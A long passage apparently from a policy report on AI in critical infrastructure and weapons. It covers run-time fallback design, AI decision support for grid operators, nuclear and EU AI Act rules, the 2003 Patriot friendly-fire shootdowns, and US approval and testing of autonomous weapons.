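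A hypothetical data centre shows how to set the switching point. The air entering its servers must not exceed a temperature T. Let *r* be the fastest rate at which the air can warm, *a* the time between checks, *b* the time the simple controller needs to stop the warming, and *s* the largest sensor error. In the worst case, the reading is just below the switching point at one check, the true temperature is higher by *s*, and the air warms at full speed until the next check and then until the simple controller takes effect. The switching point can therefore be no higher than

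**T − r × (a + b) − s**

Suppose T is 27°C, the air can warm by 0.2°C a minute, checks take place every five minutes, the simple controller needs four minutes, and the sensor error is at most 0.5°C. The switching point is then 27 − 0.2 × (5 + 4) − 0.5 = 24.7°C. The AI cannot operate in the top 2.3 degrees of the allowed range, and keeping the air cooler than necessary uses extra energy. Checking every minute would raise the switching point to 25.5°C and save some of that energy without reducing safety.

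If any of these four assumptions is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds, and the air can get too hot even though the switch works as designed.

| What goes wrong | Highest true temperature |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.0°C |
| The air warms by 0.5°C a minute | 29.7°C |
| The sensor reads 2°C too low | 28.5°C |
| The simple controller needs 15 minutes | 29.2°C |

If the air warms faster than expected, perhaps because a pump has failed, the switch comes too late. More frequent checks help with this, but not much with a faulty sensor. If the AI, the decision module and the simple controller all read the same faulty sensor, none of them can detect that the air is too hot. Engineers usually address this with separate sensors, often installing three and using the middle reading.

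An inadequate fallback may be the easiest weakness to overlook, because its faults are hard to notice when it rarely runs. The old cooling rules suited the servers of their time. If the company has since installed hotter servers, the rules may cool the air too slowly or never stop it from warming. The company can test this by practising the handover on hot days, although doing so uses some extra energy.

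Bloomfield and Rushby add that fault tolerance of this kind needs well-defined safety requirements, because without them a guard cannot detect an error. A safe way to fail also helps. A faulty train can stop, and a data centre can shut down some servers. A grid, however, has to match supply with demand at every moment, so switching everything off would itself be a disaster. A nuclear reactor can shut down within seconds, but its fuel keeps producing heat and still needs cooling.

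### What grid operators use

TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and part of Germany, has a tool called GridOptions that suggests ways to relieve overloaded lines by changing how parts of the grid connect. Operators choose one of several suggested plans and carry it out. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions as one of the first AI-based decision support tools in a control room, and says such use is "still in its infancy".

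According to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), even simple changes of this kind could reduce line congestion by 10–20%. GridOptions screens possible changes with fast load-flow calculations, which work out how power would move through the altered grid. The review *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) finds that a similar principle is becoming central to the design of AI agents for power systems. The agent calls a conventional solver instead of generating the answer itself. This protects against arithmetic errors, but the agent can still give the solver the wrong problem.

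California's grid operator, CAISO, began testing Genie, a tool based on language models, to speed up the handling of outage requests, paperwork that affects safety. Owners of power stations and lines have to submit these requests before taking equipment out of service. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes how staff read each request, look up past data from several sources and run calculations to assess the effect. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan write in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, CAISO's account of the pilot, that the AI would only make suggestions and operators would make the final decision.

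*Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026) reports that Genie is now in production. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which built Genie, so this is a vendor's account. The western region for which CAISO coordinates reliability produces more than 500 new requests for generators and 200 for transmission equipment every day, and reviewing them takes analysts about 40 hours. Each night Genie analyses more than 500 of the next day's outages in under eight minutes and flags anomalies. Human reviewers still make the final decisions.

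Forty hours for 700 requests is about 3.4 minutes each. If Genie let reviewers spend only one minute on each, they would save about 28 hours a day. Whether that saving justifies the shorter review depends on how many problems Genie misses and how many of those a reviewer would catch in a minute, but Khuhro gives neither number. When an audience at a 2026 conference asked how to test for missed events, the panel recommended comparing AI with conventional methods and keeping people as a second line of defence. The mammography experiments with misleading AI advice suggest that people catch fewer problems when the software has reported nothing wrong.

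Other operators are using AI in similarly limited ways. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), the Texas grid operator ERCOT presents machine learning as a source of recommendations for its staff. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that ERCOT is also working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for planning new grid connections. In Germany, the Fraunhofer research organisation presented a control-room assistant in April 2026 that helps with analysis but does not intervene in grid operations, according to the electrical engineers' association VDE (2026).

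Utilities also use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that uneven or unauditable outputs are holding back wider use. One expert told her that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. An inquiry into a blackout would need that record. New York has audited its utilities' use of AI and cited "growing dependency" as a risk, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

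AI has more freedom to act at the edges of the grid, where one mistake does less damage. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* modelled software that automatically adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings. In a simulation of one very cold week in Europe, the software more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. Automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing.

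RAND's researchers also ran thousands of simulations of a grid with several operators. As more operators used AI, the performance of the whole grid began to decline. Operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and the others struggled to respond to moves they had not expected. This is only a simulation, but it fits Bloomfield and Rushby's point that complex systems often fail through unexpected interactions between parts that are each working correctly. A run-time check on each AI system might miss such a failure, because every action could be within the limits set for that system.

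### Guidance and tests for control rooms

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the mandatory reliability standards for the grid in the United States and much of Canada. These standards require certified operators in real-time control posts. A 2024 NERC white paper on AI in real-time operations treats AI as support for those operators. The white paper is guidance and carries no penalties, but a utility that follows bad AI advice is still responsible for any breach of the mandatory standards.

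The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has guidance for AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. According to Wills in *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants*, the first two of its four principles are to understand AI and to consider how to use it. Such general advice leaves most of the decision to the plant's owner.

Keeping a certified operator in charge helps only if the operator notices bad advice. The European research project AI4REALNET has developed ways to test this for power grids, railways and air traffic. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, these include 62 performance indicators, 12 scenarios and protocols for measuring operators' workload and trust. Software agents simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures during the tests.

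Trust and workload matter, but a grid company also needs to know what share of wrong suggestions its operators catch. It could measure this by planting errors in simulator sessions, as a hospital could with X-ray scores. To estimate the share to within 10 percentage points, it would need about 96 wrong suggestions. At four per session, that would take 24 sessions, which a large control room could fit into its regular training. More than a few per session would make the operators unusually suspicious, so they would catch a larger share than they do in real work.

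### Nuclear plants

In September 2024 the nuclear regulators of the United States, Britain and Canada jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They suggest judging an AI system by the consequences of its failure and by how much it does without human involvement. Software that searches maintenance records would therefore need much less evidence than software that adjusts a coolant pump. Because the chance that an AI component will fail is hard to calculate, they also discuss designs that keep the plant safe if one fails. The paper sets out principles and creates no new legal duties.

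US law already restricted what AI could do when the regulators wrote the paper. Only licensed operators could manipulate a reactor's controls. A plant's owner could make some equipment changes on its own, but needed approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for changes that raised the risk by more than a minimal amount. An early use of generative AI, a system to help staff search documents at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, was well below that threshold. The plant's owner announced it in November 2024.

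Reactors already have something like the simple controller in the Simplex architecture. A conventional protection system shuts the reactor down if certain measurements exceed their limits, whether a person or an AI is running it. This makes the use of AI in ordinary control less alarming, but the AI's reliability still matters.

Suppose, for illustration, that the protection system fails once in every 10,000 times the plant needs it. If the AI's actions require one emergency shutdown a year, the protection system should fail to provide it about once in 10,000 years. If they require ten a year, it should fail about once in 1,000 years. A regulator would therefore want a limit on how often the AI's actions require a shutdown, as well as proof that the protection system works.

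### The EU's rules for critical infrastructure

The European Union's AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, classifies AI as "high-risk" if it is intended to be used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's preamble gives two examples, systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres.

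This category can be hard to apply, as Google's cooling AI shows. The AI's purpose is to save energy, not to provide safety, but the Act's definition of a safety component also includes components whose failure endangers people or property. A company could argue that the local limits prevent such danger, so the AI is not high-risk. If regulators accept that argument, companies would have a reason to build conventional limits, but regulators would have to check whether those limits work.

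The supplier of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, document its design and test its accuracy and robustness. Two of the other duties bear directly on control rooms:

- The system must record events automatically. Both the supplier and the organisation using the system must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
- People must be able to oversee the system. They need to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and be able to reject an output or stop the system. The organisation using it must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

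The logging duty would address the problem Wilden's expert describes. The oversight duty is harder to enforce, because the Act sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer should catch. A utility could train its staff and install a stop button without knowing whether anyone would press it in time.

Before selling an AI system for critical infrastructure, the supplier must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets these requirements. No outside body is involved. Public authorities can investigate, order corrections or have a system withdrawn, but usually only after it is in use. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Self-assessment is cheaper and faster, and few outsiders know both AI and grids well, but it leaves the first judgement to a company with an interest in selling the system.

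The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover software that chooses targets for a European army. A power controller sold to both an army base and a town would still have to comply with it for use in the town.

### The postponement

The duties for critical infrastructure were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Less than a week before that date, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus took effect and postponed them to December 2, 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). High-risk AI built into products that already have their own EU safety laws has until August 2, 2028.

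Industry's main argument for delay was that the technical standards were late. The Act requires, for example, that a system be accurate and robust, and the standards are supposed to explain how a supplier can show this. Without the standards, a company might pay for tests and documents that it later has to redo. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, asked for a two-year pause and complained of unclear and overlapping rules.

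Civil rights groups replied that the delay leaves people without protection while companies continue to install the systems. They also objected to reopening a law that parliament and governments had only just agreed on. Companies that had prepared for the original date also have reason to complain, because they spent money that their competitors could put off spending.

The argument about standards is strong for accuracy tests, because suppliers could reasonably disagree about what to measure. It is much weaker for logging and the power to stop a system, because grid companies already understand both from conventional equipment. The EU could have kept the original date for those duties and postponed the rest. The delay may also matter after December 2027, because a system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. A utility that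 installs a control system in 2027 could run it for many years before the Act requires anyone to assess it.

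## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot units mistakenly destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three men aboard. The system was largely rule-based, with engineers programming the criteria by which its computer labelled each object on the radar. The case is still relevant to newer weapons because official inquiries published many of their findings. The crews also had the same job as many people who now supervise AI, catching a computer's mistakes, and they had a minute or less to do it.

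### Two ways to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station in a van. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, describes two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

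Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft also fly. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to control every step of an engagement.

There were warning signs in the 1991 Gulf War. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* describes Patriot units reacting to false targets on January 18, two days before the first real missile attack on the area. Soldiers had no part in the decision to fire until units switched to a manual mode. Hawley says the Army still came out of the war trusting automatic operation too much. He warned against this in a 1992 working paper, which Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) published as *The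 Human Side of Automation*.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, a Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, coming straight at them on their radar display. They sent an electronic identification request and got no reply. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and their missile killed the jet's pilot and navigator instantly.

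The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found eight contributory factors. Several concerned IFF (identification friend or foe), in which a ground unit sends a signal and a friendly aircraft answers automatically. The Patriot battery could send encrypted requests (Mode 4), but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler Mode 1 that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's own IFF equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the cockpit did not display, so the aircrew, who had checked their switches, had no reason to follow the procedure for a failed IFF.

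Patriot used the lack of a transponder reply as one of the criteria for identifying hostile missiles. A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder therefore met the same criterion as an enemy missile. The inquiry concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shootdown, and that the missing Mode 1 codes made it more likely.

Sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide whether to engage. The British inquiry gives about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds. The two figures may be measured from different starting points. The inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

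### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready, which gave people a chance to check each target again.

On April 2, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to his aircraft carrier from central Iraq. UPI (2003) reported that in his last e-mail home he had named avoiding American Patriots as one of his main concerns. Patriot operators mistook his plane for an Iraqi ballistic missile and launched two missiles at it, killing him.

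There are two accounts of how this happened. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. One battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the command centre, which labelled the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Each unit's report made the others more confident that the jet was a missile, and the command centre ordered the launch.

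In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference produced a track where there was no missile. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile near the false track and found White's jet instead.

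The accounts differ on whether the officer intended to fire, but both say that an order from the command centre led to the launch. The news report *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* says that investigators found violations of launch procedures, but gives no details. That would fit Hawley's version but does not confirm it. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, says there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents.

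### Broad rules and incomplete tests

The first failure was in the classification rules. Engineers had based the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles on the many types available worldwide, so the criteria were very broad, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The British inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

A series of operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, according to Hawley's 2007 review. Software updates did not fully fix the problem, and crew training did not cover the test results. Developers assumed that operators would make up for the computer's errors, but nobody tested whether they could.

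Identification also had a known weakness. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises. Its task force said it was puzzled that the problem had never received enough support to be fixed properly.

### Four thousand friendly flights for every missile

Patriot's operating method suited a heavy missile attack, but over Iraq friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each engagement.

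Patriot units shot down two of the 41,000 friendly flights, or about 0.005%. But two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units hit friendly aircraft, a share of 18%. As with the sepsis alarm, this share was high because real targets were so rare.

The next table shows results for different rates of Patriot attacks on friendly flights, assuming that it also engages all nine missiles. Only the row for one in 20,500 describes what happened.

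| Friendly flights attacked | Expected number in 41,000 flights | Share of all engagements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |

Several batteries could observe the same flight, so there were far more chances for a computer error than the 41,000 flights. There were about 60 batteries in the region, and the Defense Science Board put the number of possible observations in the millions. If every battery had observed every flight once, there would have been 2.46 million observations, and an error rate of one in a million would still have produced two or three false targets.

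Testing for such low rates is difficult. Suppose the Army would accept one mistaken shootdown in every ten wars of this size, or one per 410,000 flights. By the rule of three, showing that the system meets this limit would take about 1.2 million independent test flights without an error. Those flights would have to include the broken transponders, interference and crowded routes of a real war.

### Missing links, and links that spread the error

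The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little outside information. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they contacted battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The British inquiry thought that a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The lack of a direct connection to headquarters may also explain the missing Mode 1 codes.

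The problem extended beyond the equipment of any one battery. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Navy air-defence ships could not reliably share and match their tracks. Planners had also set the Tornado's return route without considering where the Patriot batteries were and where their missiles could reach.

The F/A-18 case shows that links can also make an error more convincing. Two batteries and a command centre agreed, but their identifications were not independent. If three independent observers each mistook a jet for a missile once in 100 times, all three would do so together only once in a million times, but if the second and third copied the first, all three would be wrong once in 100 times. A useful link would have added a different kind of evidence, such as the jet's flight plan or its track from another type of radar.

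### Why the people in charge did not stop it

The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The British inquiry judged that the crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained by the existing standard, but its training had covered generic threats rather than Iraq's weapons or false alarms. An Army board of inquiry criticised "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

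Some crews had seen reasons to doubt the system. In *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004), Robert Riggs, a reporter who spent part of the war with a Patriot battery, described operators seeing false targets and friendly aircraft labelled as ballistic missiles. But an operator who knows the computer can be wrong cannot tell from that alone whether the missile now on the screen is real.

The crews had the authority to hold fire, but their main evidence about the target came from the same system they were supposed to check. They had little time to look for other evidence, and waiting could get them killed if the target really was a missile. In automatic mode, the system would fire unless they intervened.

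Long quiet periods made the job harder. The general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre described it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley argues that people are very poor at this kind of supervision because they lose track of the situation while the machine runs well and need time to catch up when something goes wrong. He concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. He also says the Army's requirement for "positive human control", which resembles later US weapons policy, often meant little more than having a person at the console.

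Keeping launchers on standby was a better safeguard than asking a tired operator to be alert, because the system could no longer fire by default. But ordering the launchers to get ready had the same effect as ordering them to fire. A separate firing command, or a switch to semi-automatic mode before the launchers became ready, would have let the operators ready the launchers without firing.

Blaming individuals would not have fixed these problems. US investigators found no negligence by those who shot down the Tornado, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In the F/A-18 case, Hawley says an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missiles in flight, though Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley thought the board was judging with hindsight.

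### The danger of waiting

Slower engagement can also lead to deaths if real missiles get through. In 2003 Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. The Defense Science Board called eight of these engagements successes and the ninth a probable success. Commanders also feared chemical warheads, so they wanted to intercept missiles at high altitude, which left less time to wait before firing.

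*Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) reports an analyst's finding that Patriot could not handle Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles in the same war.

How long a crew should wait depends on the number of real missiles. Suppose a short delay would let crews correct half of their false targets but would let an extra 5% of the real missiles through. With two false targets and nine real missiles, the delay would save one aircraft on average and let through about half a missile more. If there were 900 real missiles instead, it would still save one aircraft but let through 45 more missiles. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that defence against a mass missile attack needs a high level of automation.

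These figures do not excuse the loss of the Tornado, because tighter criteria for classifying targets as missiles, loaded identification codes and a safer return route for the aircraft would have lowered the risk without slowing the Patriot crew's response to ballistic missiles.

Missile attacks and friendly fire both remain dangers. In June 2025, US and Qatari Patriot batteries defeated an Iranian ballistic missile attack on an air base in Qatar without casualties, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. and Qatari Forces Successfully Defend Against Iranian Ballistic Missile Attack* (2025). Fabey reports in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* that six months earlier, a US Navy cruiser using a different air-defence system shot down an F/A-18 over the Red Sea in an apparent friendly-fire incident. Both pilots ejected safely.

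### What changed afterwards

The quickest and most drastic change came after the second shootdown, when the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. The units launched no more missiles in that phase of the war, so they shot down no more friendly aircraft. But Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such approval, and that Iraq happened to have no more to fire. The Air Force still held the authority to fire when he wrote in 2017.

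The British inquiry made 12 recommendations, including more research into IFF faults and closer planning of airspace. The head of the RAF's Strike Command also recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. Britain was carrying out these recommendations by May 2004. The inquiry could seek changes to Patriot itself only by passing its report to the Americans and asking British liaison officers to follow up.

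The Defense Science Board recommended fixing Mode 4, creating safe return corridors for aircraft and giving operators more control over engagements. The Army updated Patriot's software and tried out a new command post, the Fire Coordination Center, meant to give a larger team a better picture of the airspace.

Hawley, whose team took part in the first big test of these changes, reported in 2007 that mistaken shootdowns and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". The test crews had not reached the required standard in training, so it was hard to tell how much of the problem came from the new equipment. Army evaluators concluded that the updated system required more skill than the Army's training standard provided.

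The evaluator had less power to get training problems corrected than hardware faults. Before the Army releases equipment, the manager of the weapons programme has to produce a plan to correct any problems with it, and the evaluator monitors progress. The evaluator judged that it had no authority to demand a similar plan from the commands responsible for training. According to Hawley, those who requested the release of the new software mostly ignored the human problems.

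By 2017 crews were learning to question the computer's labels and practising with cases like those of 2003, and the Army had added more oversight to the firing decision. Hawley thought the most important change was the acceptance that Patriot could be wrong. But training was not much longer than before, and crews still moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when crews faced unscripted events they had not practised.

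## How the United States tests and approves autonomous weapons

Before the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, developers assumed that crews would catch the computer's mistakes, and nobody tested whether they could. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, now requires such tests under Directive 3000.09. It first issued the directive in 2012, and the latest public version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive is an internal order rather than a law, so the department can rewrite it or waive parts of it.

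### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only a single target or specific group of targets that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. "Any tank of this model" is too broad to count as a specific group. The same missile can therefore be semi-autonomous when a soldier fires it at a convoy he has selected, and autonomous when he sends it to look for any vehicle of a certain type.

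All these weapons have to go through testing and legal review. Only some also need the approval of three senior officials.

| Weapon and intended use | Senior approval? |
|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a convoy chosen by an operator | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
| Missile that searches an area for one type of vehicle | Yes |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles unless a sailor stops it | No, because it is supervised local defence |
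| The same gun with nobody able to stop it | Yes |
| Supervised gun at a base that selects and fires at people | Yes, because the exemption covers only equipment as targets |
| Jammer that disables drones without physical force | No, if it meets the rules for non-lethal weapons |

Patriot's role falls under the exemption for supervised local defence, which covers weapons that protect bases or crewed vehicles and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one at a time. These weapons are treated differently for good reason, since a crew that has to approve each shot may die before it has finished. But the exemption relies on an operator who can stop an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", and Patriot crews formally had that power in 2003, when their systems killed friendly aircrew. Under the exemption, a weapon of this kind can still be fielded without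 the review that a new type of attack drone needs.

The military service that wants a weapon makes the first judgement about whether the weapon needs senior approval. Under department rules, the service is supposed to document any claim to an exemption, once before development and again before use. A working group of officials can advise on whether approval is needed, but only if the service asks.

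The directive excludes some systems, including cyber weapons, mines and anything that isn't a weapon system. The last exclusion probably covers software that only proposes targets to people, even though acting on a wrong proposal can kill as many people as an autonomous weapon firing at the wrong target.

### An attack drone before development

Suppose the Army wants a small drone with a warhead. A soldier launches it towards a 10-by-10-kilometre area, where it circles for up to 40 minutes. If its software recognises a certain model of mobile missile launcher, the drone dives and explodes. No one approves the individual attack, so the drone is autonomous and needs senior approval.

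The drone's commanders and operators must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force with it. The directive does not define this phrase, but it can't mean that a person must approve each target, because the procedure exists to approve weapons that work without that step. For this drone, people exercise judgment mostly when they choose the area, the time and the type of target. That might be enough over a desert where the only vehicles belong to an enemy army. Over a town, much more depends on whether the software can tell a launcher from a fuel truck, which the commander can't judge from a map.

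The standard is flexible because one rule would not suit both a ship's gun and a drone that searches for targets for 40 minutes. But that flexibility means two reasonable reviewers could disagree about the same drone, and neither could show from the text that the other was wrong.

Other design requirements are more concrete. The drone must complete its attack within the area and time that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator for further instructions. Operators need a display they can understand, feedback on what the drone is doing and a clear way to deactivate it. If an enemy jams the radio link, the operator can no longer deactivate the drone, so a cautious design would have it abandon its search when the link fails. The Army might object that it wants an autonomous weapon precisely for use when the link is jammed.

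Formal development of the drone can begin only after three people approve it: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. They must confirm that the design allows for human judgement, limits the area and duration of attacks, accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target and minimises failures. They also check a preliminary legal review and the plans for testing the drone and following the department's ethical principles on AI.

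### Tests against an enemy who adapts

The drone must then work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". To meet this standard, the testers need an opposing team that hides launchers under nets, disguises them as lorries, builds decoys and interferes with navigation signals. A test against launchers parked in the open would not be enough. The testers must also look for unexpected behaviour, such as several drones diving on the same burning wreck.

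The directive sets no numerical threshold for passing tests. Testing has to provide "sufficient confidence", and the glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. The under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

Suppose the Army decides that the drone may attack at most 1 in 100 of the harmless vehicles that resemble a launcher. To show this by the rule of three, it needs 300 independent encounters with such vehicles without a mistaken attack. If each trial used up a $100,000 drone, the tests would cost $30 million. The Army could test far more cheaply by flying the drone's camera and software on an ordinary aircraft and recording which vehicles the software would have attacked, but this would not test the final dive.

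Those 300 trials would be a poor guide to how the drone performs against an enemy who had studied it. If he discovers that a certain tarpaulin makes the software mistake a school bus or a farm trailer for a launcher, he can use that trick every time. He might even want the mistake to happen. Gallego (2026), a senator from Arizona, asked the department in a letter how it balances rapid adoption against the risk of manipulation by adversaries to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths. A better test would let the opposing team keep changing its methods, and would report the overall error rate, which tricks worked and how long the developers took to counter them.

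### From the test range to the field

The drone needs a second approval before the Army can use it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman decide again, but the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. They now check results rather than plans, so testers must have demonstrated that trained people can use the drone with appropriate judgement and that developers can reprogram it fast enough to correct bad behaviour. Lawyers must also have completed a final review, and a system must be in place to monitor changes in the drone's surroundings, data and use.

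The directive sets no deadline for the reviewers, and there are no public figures for how long reviews take or what they cost. The reviewers all work under the defence secretary, so they are independent of the Army's programme office but not of the leadership that wants more autonomous weapons. Congress can monitor the process from outside the department because laws passed in 2023 and 2024 require the department to notify it of changes to the directive and to report each year on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

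After approval, the drone will need updates. If an enemy starts using a new decoy, for example, the developers may retrain the recognition software within days. The new version needs testing to check that critical safety features still work. It needs both senior approvals again only if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures take it outside the original approval.

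Whether a change needs a new review therefore depends largely on how broadly the officials wrote that approval. If they approved one launcher model in open desert, using the drone in a city or against a second model would probably require a new review. The Army could make both changes without one if the officials approved "mobile missile systems" in general. The policy calls for both fast correction and careful re-review, but has no equivalent of the pre-agreed change plans that the Food and Drug Administration accepts for medical software.

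When there is an urgent military need, any of the officials involved in approvals can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior reviews. The waiver covers only those reviews, so the duties to test the drone and allow for human judgement remain. The text does not set an expiry date for waivers or define urgency.

### The update ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, gave the defence secretary 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. The 2023 text remains the latest public version, so it is unclear whether the department missed the deadline or issued an update without publishing it.

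The second possibility is plausible. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report, the military approved a revised targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The doctrine describes a future move from systems in which people initiate actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

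People cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the directive's existing definitions rather than replacing them. Clearer definitions would help classify the drone, because its category depends on whether a list of targets counts as a "specific group". But an update could equally widen the exemptions, and the drone might then need no senior approval.

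### Fewer testers

Under the directive, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets standards for operational tests of autonomous weapons. Congress created the office in 1983 to judge whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The office must approve the operational test plans of the programmes it oversees, and it judges the results.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46, made up of 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He also ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant work, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year. The office has since dropped programmes from its oversight list.

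A programme dropped from the office's oversight list must still test its weapon, because the testing rules apply either way. The services have their own test organisations, which are separate from the teams that develop weapons. But the programme loses a second opinion from someone outside the service that wants the weapon. If the attack drone were not on the list, the Army could choose the decoys, run the trials and judge the results, and the three senior officials would base their decision on the Army's own report.

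Hegseth's argument has some merit, since two sets of testers can duplicate work and a large office can slow down a simple programme. Cutting duplication would be easier to defend if the department had first shown which checks never found anything. Poor testing can also cause delays. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) covers a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO made 13 recommendations for improving the department's test policies to get weapons to troops faster.

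### What the October 2026 audit found

A later GAO report, *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, examined how the department carries out its policy on "Responsible AI", a programme for making AI safe and lawful enough that soldiers will trust it. The department reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026, from image analysis to automatic target recognition. A central office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), issues guidance that the separate parts of the department are supposed to follow.

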